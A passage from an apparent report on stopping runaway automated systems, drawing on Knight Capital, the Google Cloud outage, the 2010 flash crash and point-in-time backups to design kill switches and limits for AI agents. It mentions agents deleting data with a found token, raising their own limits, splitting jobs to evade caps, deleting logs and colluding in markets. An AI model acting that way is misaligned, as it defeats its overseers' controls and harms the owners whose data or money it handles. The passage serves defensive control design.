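The $2 million limit is the most striking of these. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others, which makes $6.65 billion of positions in 2,700 seconds:

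$$\frac{\$6.65\text{ billion}}{2{,}700\text{ s}} \approx \$2.5\text{ million per second}$$

At that rate, an automatic stop tied to the account's existing limit would have fired in about a second. That rate is an average over the whole 45 minutes. The rate at the open was probably lower because only one server was faulty at first, but even at a tenth of the average, the stop would have fired in eight seconds.

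Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions. The same percentage loss on a $2 million position would have been about $140,000. If the stop had taken effect ten seconds later, the position would have grown at the average rate to about $27 million, and the loss would have been about $1.8 million.

A $2 million limit might have been too tight to enforce, because the account held other positions and could have exceeded it on an ordinary busy day. But Knight could have afforded a much looser one. A $100 million limit would have triggered after about 41 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million.

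A simpler control is to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which doesn't depend on choosing the right dollar amount. The SEC faulted Knight for not doing this. Each customer order led to almost 19,000 trades on average. A rule that halted the router once it had traded more shares than the customer ordered would have stopped it during the first few orders, whatever they were worth.

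Both controls measure what the actor sends out, so they work even when nobody knows why it has gone wrong. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a count of records changed, money paid or messages sent, taken where the agent's requests reach the database or the bank.

### Stopping before diagnosing

Knight's staff tried to find the cause before they stopped the router. Whether to stop first depends on how much damage continues in the meantime. Let $d$ be the damage per minute if the fault is real, $s$ the cost per minute of a needless stop, and $p$ the chance that the fault is real. Stopping costs less than carrying on during the investigation if

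$$p \times d > (1-p) \times s, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{s}{d+s}$$

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. Suppose, for illustration, that a needless stop would have cost it $100,000 a minute. Stopping would then have been right if the chance of a real fault was at least 1%. Senior staff could see a position they couldn't explain growing by millions of dollars, which surely put the chance above 1%. But they did not yet know how large the loss would be, so a firm should work out this threshold for each system beforehand.

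The calculation assumes that the stopped state is safe. After a trading router stops, the firm still holds whatever the router bought. An agent interrupted while moving records may leave some of them in neither the old location nor the new one. A firm therefore has to define what "stopped" means for each system and test it. For some systems, it may be best to finish the current record before halting.

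Staff who postpone the diagnosis also have to preserve the evidence. CPMI-IOSCO's *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016), written jointly by a committee of central banks and the international organisation of securities regulators, accepts that investigators may have to wait while staff restore critical systems, provided the operator preserves the logs. For systems that use AI, CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026) suggests recording each input and output, the model version, its confidence score, the action taken and any human override. An agent that can delete its own logs can destroy this evidence along with the data.

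### Who may stop the actor, and what the stop has to cut off

The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. In NIST's contingency plan, a senior official activates the response, which takes too long for a fault that costs about $10 million a minute. CPMI-IOSCO's 2026 toolkit recommends emergency procedures that managers authorise in advance and the operator tests regularly. These procedures specify who may use them, under what conditions, what actions they may take and the risks of those actions.

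For a firm that runs AI agents, such a procedure could be short. A program may automatically cut off an agent that passes a numerical limit. The engineer on call may cut off an agent on suspicion, without asking anyone. Only a manager who has seen an explanation may reconnect it. Stopping should be easier than restarting, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a needless restart. The firm shouldn't punish engineers for false alarms, since an engineer who expects blame will wait to be sure.

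Ending the agent's process is often not enough. Other copies may still be running, jobs it has already queued may go ahead, and its credentials still work. If someone had closed the coding tool at PocketOS just before the deletion, the token the agent had found would have remained valid for the next session. A complete stop has to end all the agent's processes, revoke its credentials and cancel any queued jobs. Similarly, some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders that the firm had sent and the market had not yet filled.

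Revoking credentials is quick only if the agent has its own. If it shares a password with the payroll system, cutting off the agent also stops payroll, so whoever has to decide will hesitate.

The stop must also be somewhere the actor can't change it. An agent with administrator rights over its own servers may be able to raise its limits or restart itself, whether from malice or a misguided attempt to finish its task. CPMI-IOSCO describes a separate management channel that lets administrators reach a system even when the main network is down or controlled by an attacker. A kill switch and the monitoring that triggers it need the same kind of independence.

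### The Market Access Rule

US regulators had required automatic limits on orders before Knight failed. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. It applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Its text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls "reasonably designed" to do the following:

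- reject orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- reject orders whose price or size is out of range, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates;
- restrict trading systems to people and accounts that the firm has approved;
- send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

The broker must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer who trades through the broker's connection cannot loosen them. The broker must also document its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

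The rule's most useful feature is that its limits apply before an order reaches the market. Exchanges have their own halts, which act on a stock or on the whole market, but a limit inside the firm can reject the first order that goes too far. The rule sets no deadline for responding to an incident and does not mention a kill switch. Orders that break a limit don't require a fast human response because they never leave the firm.

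Knight was already subject to the rule and had concluded after a review that it complied. In that review, it listed its controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Because of a drafting error that nobody noticed, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 it ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend, and on Monday morning one trading desk was still using the test data to quote prices. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards to the system involved but did not look broadly at whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

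The $12 million penalty was the first under the rule (SEC, 2013). It was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the loss was a much stronger reason to fix the controls. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, a summary of findings by the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports that some firms still set unreasonable capital and credit limits. For example, a $10 billion limit on Knight's router would have nominally complied with the rule but never triggered.

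The same regulator now suggests that firms may need new kinds of oversight for AI agents, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). An agent that trades through a broker is already subject to the order limits, because the rule applies to orders regardless of who or what created them. A company's database has no equivalent protection from the company's own agent unless the company builds it.

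### Google Cloud, June 2025

Unlike Knight, Google had prepared an off switch before its outage of 12 June 2025. The incident report that Ventrata copied gives the times.

| Time after the faulty policy change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Seconds | The policy reached every region |
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers were working on the incident |
| Within 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were putting the off switch in place |
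| About 25 minutes | The off switch was ready to roll out |
| Within 40 minutes | The rollout was complete, and smaller regions were recovering |
| About 1 hour | Google posted its first public notice |

Google had released the faulty code two weeks earlier, on 29 May, one region at a time. Releasing in stages normally catches faults while they are still small. This fault appeared only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none arrived during the release, so the release did not expose it. When such a policy did arrive, Google's systems copied it around the world almost instantly.

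Getting the prebuilt switch ready and rolling it out took about thirty of the forty minutes. The switch turned off only one part of the policy checker, so engineers had to know that this part was to blame before they could use it. A broad switch, such as one that disconnects a trading router, can be used without a diagnosis, but it also shuts down everything that is still working. It makes sense to have both, and to use the broad one first if damage is still growing.

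Knight and Google took about the same time to stop their faults, 45 and 40 minutes respectively. In the loss model, almost all of Google's loss came from the outage, and service returned once the checker was running. Knight could stop its router completely and still own billions of dollars of unwanted shares, so the response that was good enough for Google would have been disastrous there.

Restarting the policy checker caused a second problem in Google's larger regions, where its many separate tasks overloaded the database behind them and delayed recovery. The checker lacked the usual protection, randomised exponential backoff. With backoff, each task waits a random time between zero and $b \times 2^k$ seconds after its $k$-th failed attempt, where $b$ is a short starting interval. If $b$ is one second, 10,000 tasks that have each failed five times will spread their next attempts over 32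 seconds, at about 310 a second. Google's engineers instead limited how fast new tasks could start and sent some of the traffic to other databases.

The outage also took down the tools people needed to respond. Google's status page ran on the affected systems, and so did some customers' monitoring. GitLab's *Incident Review*, an account by one affected customer, records that Google acknowledged the fault on its status page at 18:49, six minutes before GitLab's own services began to recover. GitLab did not note until 20:00 that Google had identified the cause, which Google's engineers had known for about two hours. Customers in this position have to choose a response without knowing what is wrong, so an alarm or a kill switch should not depend on the system it watches.

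CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* also reports that Google plans to make the checker fail open, so that requests go through if the check itself breaks. This is reasonable for quotas, since letting some customers exceed theirs for an hour is better than refusing everyone. A limit on payments or deletions should instead fail closed, because otherwise a fault that breaks the limit also removes the only restraint on the actor.

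### The two-hour rule and the danger of resuming too soon

Once the actor has stopped, operators are under pressure to restore the service. This pressure is strongest for financial market infrastructures, such as the major payment systems, clearing houses and securities depositories, because banks that can't settle their debts on time may bring down others. Under international principles from 2012, these infrastructures should be able to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day.

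CPMI-IOSCO applied the two-hour target to cyberattacks in 2016. Central Banking's *Experts question CPMI-Iosco cyber guidance* reports industry objections that resuming quickly after an extreme attack would be difficult and even dangerous. An operator that restarts with the attacker still in its systems, or with corrupted balances, may spread the damage to every bank connected to it.

Under the guidance, operators must design and test their systems so that they can resume safely within two hours, even in extreme but plausible scenarios. In an actual incident, they should judge when to resume so that the risks do not grow, bearing in mind that settling by the end of the day is crucial. They should also plan for missing the two-hour target. The two-hour requirement therefore applies to the operator's ability to resume, and the decision to restart is separate.

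This is a sensible compromise, but it makes the target harder to enforce because an operator that isn't ready can present its delay as caution. Testing is the main protection against that excuse. The Full FX's *CPMI Reports Highlights “Serious” Cyber Security Concern in FMIs* reports that, in a later assessment, a small number of operators did not yet have response and recovery plans designed to meet the two-hour target.

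The 2026 toolkit goes further towards the critics' position. CPMI-IOSCO warns that an operator that simply resumes within two hours may return to the vulnerable state in which the attack occurred. Its conditions for resuming safely include completely removing the root cause, checking that the restored systems and data are sound, and confirming that nothing has spread to connected organisations. These steps are hard to fit into two hours, and the toolkit is voluntary.

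Several of its suggestions reduce the conflict by changing what has to resume. An operator can bring back only its most critical payments, process some of them partly by hand or extend the business day. It can check its backups in an environment cut off from the live system while it investigates the cause. It can also keep a second facility that uses different technology, so that one fault doesn't disable both. Ordinary standby servers would not have helped Knight or Google, because all eight of Knight's servers held the old code and all of Google's regions ran the same checker. But a second system built on different technology is expensive and may bring faults of its own.

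Recovery is often easier when an AI agent caused the damage, because the organisation can restore the service before it reconnects the agent. A shop can reopen within its recovery time objective (RTO) with the agent still disconnected, and staff can do the agent's work by hand or leave it undone for a week. This doesn't work where the automated system is the service, as with a trading router.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* describes how to reconnect an organisation cut off after a cyber incident in phases, starting with the technical connection and resuming business afterwards. A phased return would also suit an agent, which could start with read-only access, then make changes under a low cap, and later return to its normal limits.

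Regulators have also begun to accept measures other than time. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* lets payment system operators set their tolerance for disruption by the number of users affected or the volume and value of payments disrupted, as well as by the length of an outage. A limit on users or payments affected can cover a fault that does all its damage in the first minute.

### Automated responders

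People needed at least 40 minutes in both cases, which is a strong argument for letting programs respond. CPMI-IOSCO recommends automated controls that halt compromised services before the problem spreads. But a program can respond wrongly as fast as the original actor made its mistake.

A program that stopped the router at a fixed limit would have prevented almost all of Knight's loss. But if Knight had instead installed a program that reversed the latest release whenever something looked wrong, it would have removed the new code from the seven healthy servers within seconds, making all eight faulty almost from the start. Cloudflare's automatic return to its previous settings carries the same risk, since it helps only if those settings are sound.

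Programs should be free to stop an actor on their own in most cases, because a mistaken stop causes an outage, which the firm can usually estimate in advance. A mistaken repair can cause new damage of any size, so programs should make a repair on their own only where the firm has tested that particular repair, including on systems in a mixed state like Knight's.

Even a stop can be too risky to leave entirely to a program. If a faulty sensor makes every server in a payment system look broken, an automated responder could shut down the whole system, and an attacker might provoke this. A cap can limit the damage, for example by letting the responder disconnect at most 20 of 200 servers without a person's approval. But if all 200 have failed together, as Google's regions did, the cap leaves 180 faulty servers running. The cap is worth having where an outage is the worst outcome, as it was for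 Google, but where an actor can pay out money or delete records, it is better to go without the cap and accept an occasional needless shutdown.

The quality of the signal also matters. Knight's position monitor gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy, so an automatic stop that relied on it might have triggered late or on the wrong day. Counting orders as they leave the router avoids that delay.

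False alarms also add up. Suppose a company's agents do 10,000 jobs a day, one of which is harmful, and an automatic rule stops 99% of harmful jobs and 0.5% of harmless ones. The rule will stop about 50 harmless jobs a day. If each takes five minutes to review, an engineer will spend about four hours a day releasing them, which may still be worthwhile if a harmful job costs thousands of dollars. The greater danger is that the engineer gets used to releasing stopped jobs and releases the harmful one too, as people do with approval prompts.

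An AI model could reduce these false alarms by using context. A fixed limit can't distinguish a planned clean-up of old records from a runaway deletion, but a model that has read the day's work schedule might. A model can also misread the situation, and if it resembles the agent it supervises, it may make the same mistake at the same moment. Neither Knight nor Google had an AI model choosing the response, so we can't infer much from their failures about how well one would do. Until there is better evidence, a cautious arrangement would let the model order additional stops but not lift a fixed limit or restore an agent's access.

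## Trading halts after the flash crash of 2010

Exchanges have used automatic trading halts for decades, and their records show second by second what happened before and after each one. Most of the current US rules followed the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour.

### The sell order of 6 May 2010

The fullest account comes from staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. They released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

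Bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous all day. By mid-afternoon, standing orders to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had fallen by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts to protect the shares it held against a further fall. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, values the contracts at over $4 billion. CNNMoney (2010) notes that many reports named the seller as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

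The fund manager used a program to place the orders. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold the contracts in about twenty minutes, whereas the staff found that the same trader had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

Volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms that buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts and then traded them among themselves. In one period of about 14 seconds, they traded about 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The program counted these trades as volume, so it sold faster.

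A simple model shows the feedback. Suppose other business amounts to $U$ contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to $k$ trades, including resales. Volume in minute $n$ is then

$$V_n = U + 0.09\,k\,V_{n-1}$$

If $k = 5$, volume settles at about $1.8U$, and the program sells about 80% faster than it would if its sales didn't add to volume. If $k$ is above about 11, volume rises every minute until the order is complete. Nobody knows the true $k$, which must have changed from minute to minute.

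By 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. All investors reducing their holdings, including the one running the program, had sold a net 80,000, while those increasing theirs had bought 50,000. The gap of 30,000 was smaller than the program's own sales. High-frequency and other short-term traders could fill it only briefly, and when they started selling too, the price fell about 3% in four minutes and then another 1.7% in fifteen seconds.

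### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically stopped trading in its E-Mini market for five seconds. A safeguard against chains of stop orders triggered the pause. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. CME's software paused trading before carrying out stop orders that would move the price beyond a set range. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place.

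Some of the selling pressure eased during the five-second pause, and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and then began to rise.

The program kept selling after the pause, until 2:51. It had about 40,000 contracts left, so it must have sold roughly 7,000 a minute during the recovery, compared with 2,700 a minute during the fall. Prices rose anyway because buyers had returned. The pause probably helped by giving them time to check prices and place orders, though no one can know whether prices would have recovered without it.

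Individual shares kept falling because the pause covered only the futures. Trading firms' own automatic stops had switched off many of their systems when prices moved too far. Staff then had to decide whether the prices were real and how much more risk to take. Each stop was sensible for the firm that used it, but together they removed many of the buyers. According to Daly's *The Telltale Trade*, shares also fell because firms that usually fill small investors' orders themselves began sending some of those orders to the exchanges to avoid committing their own money.

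Many of those sell orders accepted any price, so they matched placeholder bids of as little as one cent once the real buyers had gone. Firms had posted these bids only to meet a duty to quote a price. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, worth about $40 earlier that afternoon, briefly traded at one cent. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values shortly before, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices had returned to reasonable levels by 3:00 p.m.

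Two other safeguards did little. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of its shares, but orders could go to other exchanges. The market-wide halt required the Dow Jones index to fall 10%, and it fell just over 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold no longer applied after 2:30 p.m.

### Rival explanations

CME Group (2010), which had an interest in defending its own market, rejected the focus on one order. It argued that the order's 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program selling them was running. Even if both figures are right, the program could still have contributed to the crash, because much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The program accounted for about 44% of the net selling by longer-term investors up to 2:45 p.m.

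*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017) concluded from trading records that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made the fall worse. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders mattered that afternoon is still disputed. The evidence for the trading pause doesn't depend on resolving that dispute, because the pause worked without anyone identifying a cause.

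### How US halts work today

Later in May 2010, the SEC was working with the exchanges on a limit to how far a single share's price could move before trading paused. The first version, introduced in June, paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. It acted only after a trade had taken place, so one mistaken trade could halt a share that was otherwise trading normally. This happened to the Washington Post Company's shares in the first week.

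Limit up-limit down, which began to replace it in 2013 and became permanent in 2019, rejects the bad trade first:

1. A central data service averages each share's trades over the previous five minutes to get a reference price.
2. It sets a band above and below that price, and exchanges may not trade the share outside the band.
3. If the best offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the best bid rises to the top, the share enters a "limit state".
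4. If normal trading does not return within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every US exchange.
5. The listing exchange collects orders during the pause and reopens with an auction at a single price. If buyers and sellers are still too far apart, it extends the pause and widens the range of acceptable prices.

For a large company's share with a reference price of $100, the band runs from $95 to $105. The widths depend on the price and type of share:

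| Reference price | S&P 500 and Russell 1000 shares, and many exchange-traded products | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

Some price bands double in width for the last 25 minutes of the day. The system was designed for the regular session, from 9:30 to 16:00 in New York, so exchanges that add overnight trading need other protection for those hours.

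The market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. The SEC made the current thresholds permanent in 2022.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | A 15-minute halt, if the fall occurs before 15:25 |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, if the fall occurs before 15:25 |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day, whatever the time |

The first two thresholds can each stop trading only once a day. They are also quite hard to reach. The index fell about 6% on 4 April 2025 without a market-wide halt.

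### When halts went wrong

On 24 August 2015, US markets opened in disorder after a sharp fall in Chinese shares. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts in individual securities that day, including 1,058 in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade on an exchange like a share. The affected products averaged more than three halts each.

A fund normally trades close to the value of its basket, because trading firms buy it when its price is below that value and sell it when its price is above. These firms need to know what the basket is worth, and they held back because many of the underlying shares had not opened or were paused. At their lowest points, one large fund tracking the S&P 500 had fallen about 8%, and another tracking the same index had fallen about a quarter.

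The halts also slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund is worth $100 but its first trade of the day is at $70. The band is then centred on $70, and a trade at the correct price falls outside it. If each reopening can raise the price by 5%, the fund needs eight reopenings to get back to $100, which takes forty minutes with a five-minute pause for each. Many of the halts that morning stopped prices from rising. The exchanges have since changed how they reopen shares, so the permitted range now widens when an auction fails.

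China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On the first day, the index had fallen 5% by the early afternoon, and the loss reached 7% within minutes of reopening. On 7 January, the index hit both limits within half an hour of the opening, after about 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

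The two limits were too close together. Anyone still holding shares after the first halt knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day, which was a good reason to sell at once. But investors also had other reasons to sell that week, since the currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

Economists call this rush towards a limit the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024) model it in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, the more optimistic investors borrow to buy more shares. They can usually keep their debts under control by selling as the price falls, but they cannot sell during a halt, so they have to cut their borrowing before it begins. The remaining buyers are more cautious and pay less. The price therefore falls faster and swings more as it nears the limit, which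 makes a halt more likely.

A simpler calculation gives a sense of the size of this effect. For a price that moves randomly with volatility $\sigma$, the chance of touching a limit at distance $x$ within time $\tau$ is

$$P = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{\tau}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If the limit is 1% away, an hour remains and volatility is 1% an hour, the chance is about 32%. If the approaching limit raises volatility by half, the chance is about 50%.

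Chen and colleagues also find in US market data that volatility rises as the index approaches its limit. This fits the model, but volatility tends to rise in falling markets anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the limit contributed.

### March 2020

The US market-wide halts had their first real test when markets fell at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Falls of 7% triggered a halt four times in eight trading days.

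| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56 | −5.2% |

The market never reached the 13% limit, even though it closed below the level of the first halt on three of the four days. In 2021, a working group of exchanges and other market firms reviewed the four days. It concluded that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm, found little sign of a magnet effect, and recommended keeping the thresholds.

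The group was partly reviewing its own members' system, and four halts is a small sample. Still, the contrast with China is large. The first two US limits are six percentage points apart, compared with two in China, so a trader who comes back after the first halt is less likely to be locked in. The evidence favours halts with widely spaced limits, but gives little reason to think that a halt can prevent a fall when investors have good reasons to sell.

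### What should trip a halt on an AI agent

Although a database has no market price to watch, the owner of an AI agent that edits one can count the records the agent changes, much as Knight could have counted the orders leaving its router.

CME's pause is a useful model because the software calculated what the waiting orders would do before carrying them out. Many databases can similarly run a deletion provisionally, report how many rows it affects, and cancel it if the number exceeds a limit. This check can stop even a single destructive command, but it can't help when a service carries out commands immediately and offers no preview.

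The owner must also decide what to compare the count with. The 2010 program was limited to 9% of recent trading volume, which its own sales increased. A limit that lets an agent change "up to 5% of recent activity" has the same flaw, because the faster the agent works, the more it is allowed to do.

A limit measured from a moving reference can miss slow damage too. Under limit up-limit down, a share that loses 4% every five minutes may never reach its band, because the reference price follows it down, yet after an hour it has lost 39%. The market-wide halts catch a slow fall across the whole market because they measure from the previous close, which is fixed. An agent needs both kinds of limit, one on sudden changes and another on the total since a fixed time. A shop might allow an agent 200 price changes in a minute and 2,000 in a day.

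### Systems that depend on the halted one

A halt can cause damage elsewhere if other systems keep relying on the one that stopped. In May 2010, futures trading stopped while shares kept trading, and in August 2015, pauses in the trading of some shares left the funds that held them without a reliable value.

Suppose a shop uses one agent to update its stock levels and another to accept orders. If a circuit breaker halts the stock agent, the order agent keeps selling based on the last stock figures. At 40 orders a minute, it accepts 1,200 orders in half an hour against figures that may be wrong. Halting both agents would avoid this but close the shop. It may be better to mark the stock figures as stale and let the order agent sell only items with plenty in reserve.

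The owner has to decide in advance what each dependent system should do when its source halts. It could stop too, continue with tighter limits or switch to another source. The halted system should also send an explicit signal, because silence can also mean that nothing has changed.

Too many separate halts are also a problem. If each of twenty agents stops whenever its inputs look odd, one bad input can stop them all within seconds, much as trading firms' own safeguards took buyers out of the market in 2010. This may be acceptable for agents that only edit records, but it is more dangerous when agents provide something others need during the emergency, such as buying shares or paying out benefits.

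### How activity should resume

The five-second pause worked because other people and programs used the time to act. An agent working alone has no buyers to correct its mistake. If it stops for five seconds and resumes with the same instructions and information, it will do what it was about to do, as the sell program did after trading resumed at 2:45:33. Pausing an agent is therefore useful only if a person or another program reviews its work in the meantime, and the pause has to last as long as the review takes.

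A timer is a poor way to decide when to restart an agent. Markets reopen on a timetable because closing them is costly to everyone who needs to trade, and because new orders bring new information. An agent's owner can usually leave it disconnected until a person has seen an explanation of what went wrong.

The reopening auction is worth copying. Before trading resumes, the exchange collects orders, works out one price for all of them and checks that the price is acceptable. An agent could similarly queue its proposed actions during a halt, and its owner could then review their combined effect. Two hundred refunds to the same bank account are easier to spot in a list than one at a time. Each queued action needs an expiry time, because an action that was right at noon may be wrong by evening.

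### Whether agents rush towards a limit

In Chen and colleagues' model, investors rush to sell before a halt only if they know where the limit is, hold something they don't want to be stuck with, and would lose by letting others sell first. A lone agent tidying a database meets none of these conditions, so it has no reason to speed up at its 900th change when the limit is 1,000. The magnet effect is therefore a weak argument against circuit breakers for a single agent.

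Agents that share a limit have a reason to rush. Suppose ten agents may make 1,000 changes an hour between them, and each can see how much is left. When 100 remain, an agent with 50 changes still to make does better to make them at once than to wait. If all ten do this, they attempt 500 changes, and the 100 that go through are the fastest, not necessarily the most important. Giving each agent its own allowance of 100 removes the race but wastes whatever the less active agents don't use.

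A lone agent may still respond to its limit in other ways. If it can see the limit and mainly aims to finish the task, it might split one large job into several small ones that each stay below the limit. This is evasion rather than a magnet effect, and a fixed daily total guards against it. Hiding the limit might also help, but then a well-behaved agent couldn't warn its owner that a legitimate job is too large.

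### AI traders and the Bank of England

AI trading agents could meet all the conditions for a rush, and they would be trading in markets full of similar agents. The Bank of England has been studying this. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, its deputy governor for financial stability warns that agents responding in the same way to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress (Breeden, 2026). The danger is greater if the agents' objectives drift away from what their owners intended.

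Breeden suggests investigating guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also mentions other options, such as building public policy goals into the agents' objectives, and does not propose a threshold. She doubts that a person can realistically check every action an agent takes, which makes an automatic limit more attractive but doesn't settle which quantity should trigger it.

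Breeden describes simulations that the Bank of England is running with the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub and Germany's central bank, which are meant to show what features of an agent's design lead to herding. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank cited its testing in response to a parliamentary committee that had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach. Simulations could compare different trading halts at little expense, which is not possible in real markets. How well the results apply to real markets will depend on whether the simulated agents behave like the ones that firms eventually use.

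Reuters (2024) reported a warning from Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, that trading models could learn to profit by making a shock worse. Such a model might sell early to help push the price to a known halt threshold, then buy back from investors who had rushed to get out.

Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. On 11 November 2026 he gave a speech on the subject, "Principals and Agents", listed among the Bank's *Speeches*. He warned that autonomous agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The threat to that supply matters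 most for halts, since the pause in 2010 worked only because buyers came back. Later that month, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the full committee had also examined how agents at different institutions might react to similar information.

Traders doubt that such agents are close. They expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep people in these jobs for a while, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). They have an obvious interest in that forecast, but it fits Breeden's account, in which trading firms currently use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. She adds that this could change quickly.

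Halts for AI traders may also require a fallback market for people. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that people may be unable to understand or predict how AI agents will act, even though the agents can learn how people behave. If that is right, fifteen minutes to think will help human traders less than it did in 2020. Brunnermeier recommends segmented markets that preserve a human fallback. A regulator could then stop the agents for longer, because people would still have somewhere to trade.

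## Backup frequency and continuous data protection

A circuit breaker lets some wrong changes through before it trips, and reversing them usually requires a copy of the data from before the first one. If a firm takes hourly snapshots, restoring that copy discards, on average, half an hour of good work done before the first wrong change. Continuous data protection (CDP) prevents most of this loss by recording every change as it happens. It shortens the outage much less, and an actor working at machine speed can destroy or use up the change history that CDP relies on.

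### Restoring to a chosen moment

A continuous data protection (CDP) system keeps a base copy of the data and a journal that records every later change with its time. To restore the data as they stood at 13:39, the system loads a base copy from before then and replays the journal up to that time. Operators don't have to choose the restore point in advance. Some products sold as CDP instead take a copy every 15 minutes or so and can restore the data only to those moments.

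Many databases already keep such a journal. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, calls its journal the write-ahead log and uses it mainly to recover from crashes. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains how to use the same log for backup:

1. The database writes every change to log files, normally of 16 megabytes each.
2. When a file is full, a script copies it to storage elsewhere.
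3. Now and then, the administrator makes a base backup of the whole database, which can stay in use meanwhile.
4. To recover, staff load the base backup, set a stopping point and let the database replay the log up to it.

Continuous data protection would have helped the online shop whose clean-up script started deleting orders at 13:40. The staff restored the 13:00 snapshot and lost eighty minutes of orders. With a log, they could have gone back to 13:39 and lost about forty minutes, within their one-hour recovery point objective (RPO). Those forty minutes are the time it took to stop the script, which no backup system can shorten.

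The RPO depends on how quickly changes are copied off the machine. PostgreSQL copies a log file only when it is full, so a quiet database can hold hours of changes that exist nowhere else. Administrators can make it close files early, and the PostgreSQL documentation suggests doing so about once a minute. Each file takes up 16 megabytes however little it contains, so closing one every minute produces 23 gigabytes a day, and closing one every second produces about 1.4 terabytes a day.

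Amazon RDS, AWS's database hosting service, uploads its logs every five minutes. AWS's *Backup and recovery for Amazon RDS* says customers can restore to any second in the retention period except, typically, the last five minutes. This gap rarely matters after a mistaken edit, because staff restore to a moment before the mistake, and the log covering that moment has usually been uploaded by the time they start. It does matter if an agent deletes the server, because any logs the server hasn't uploaded are deleted too.

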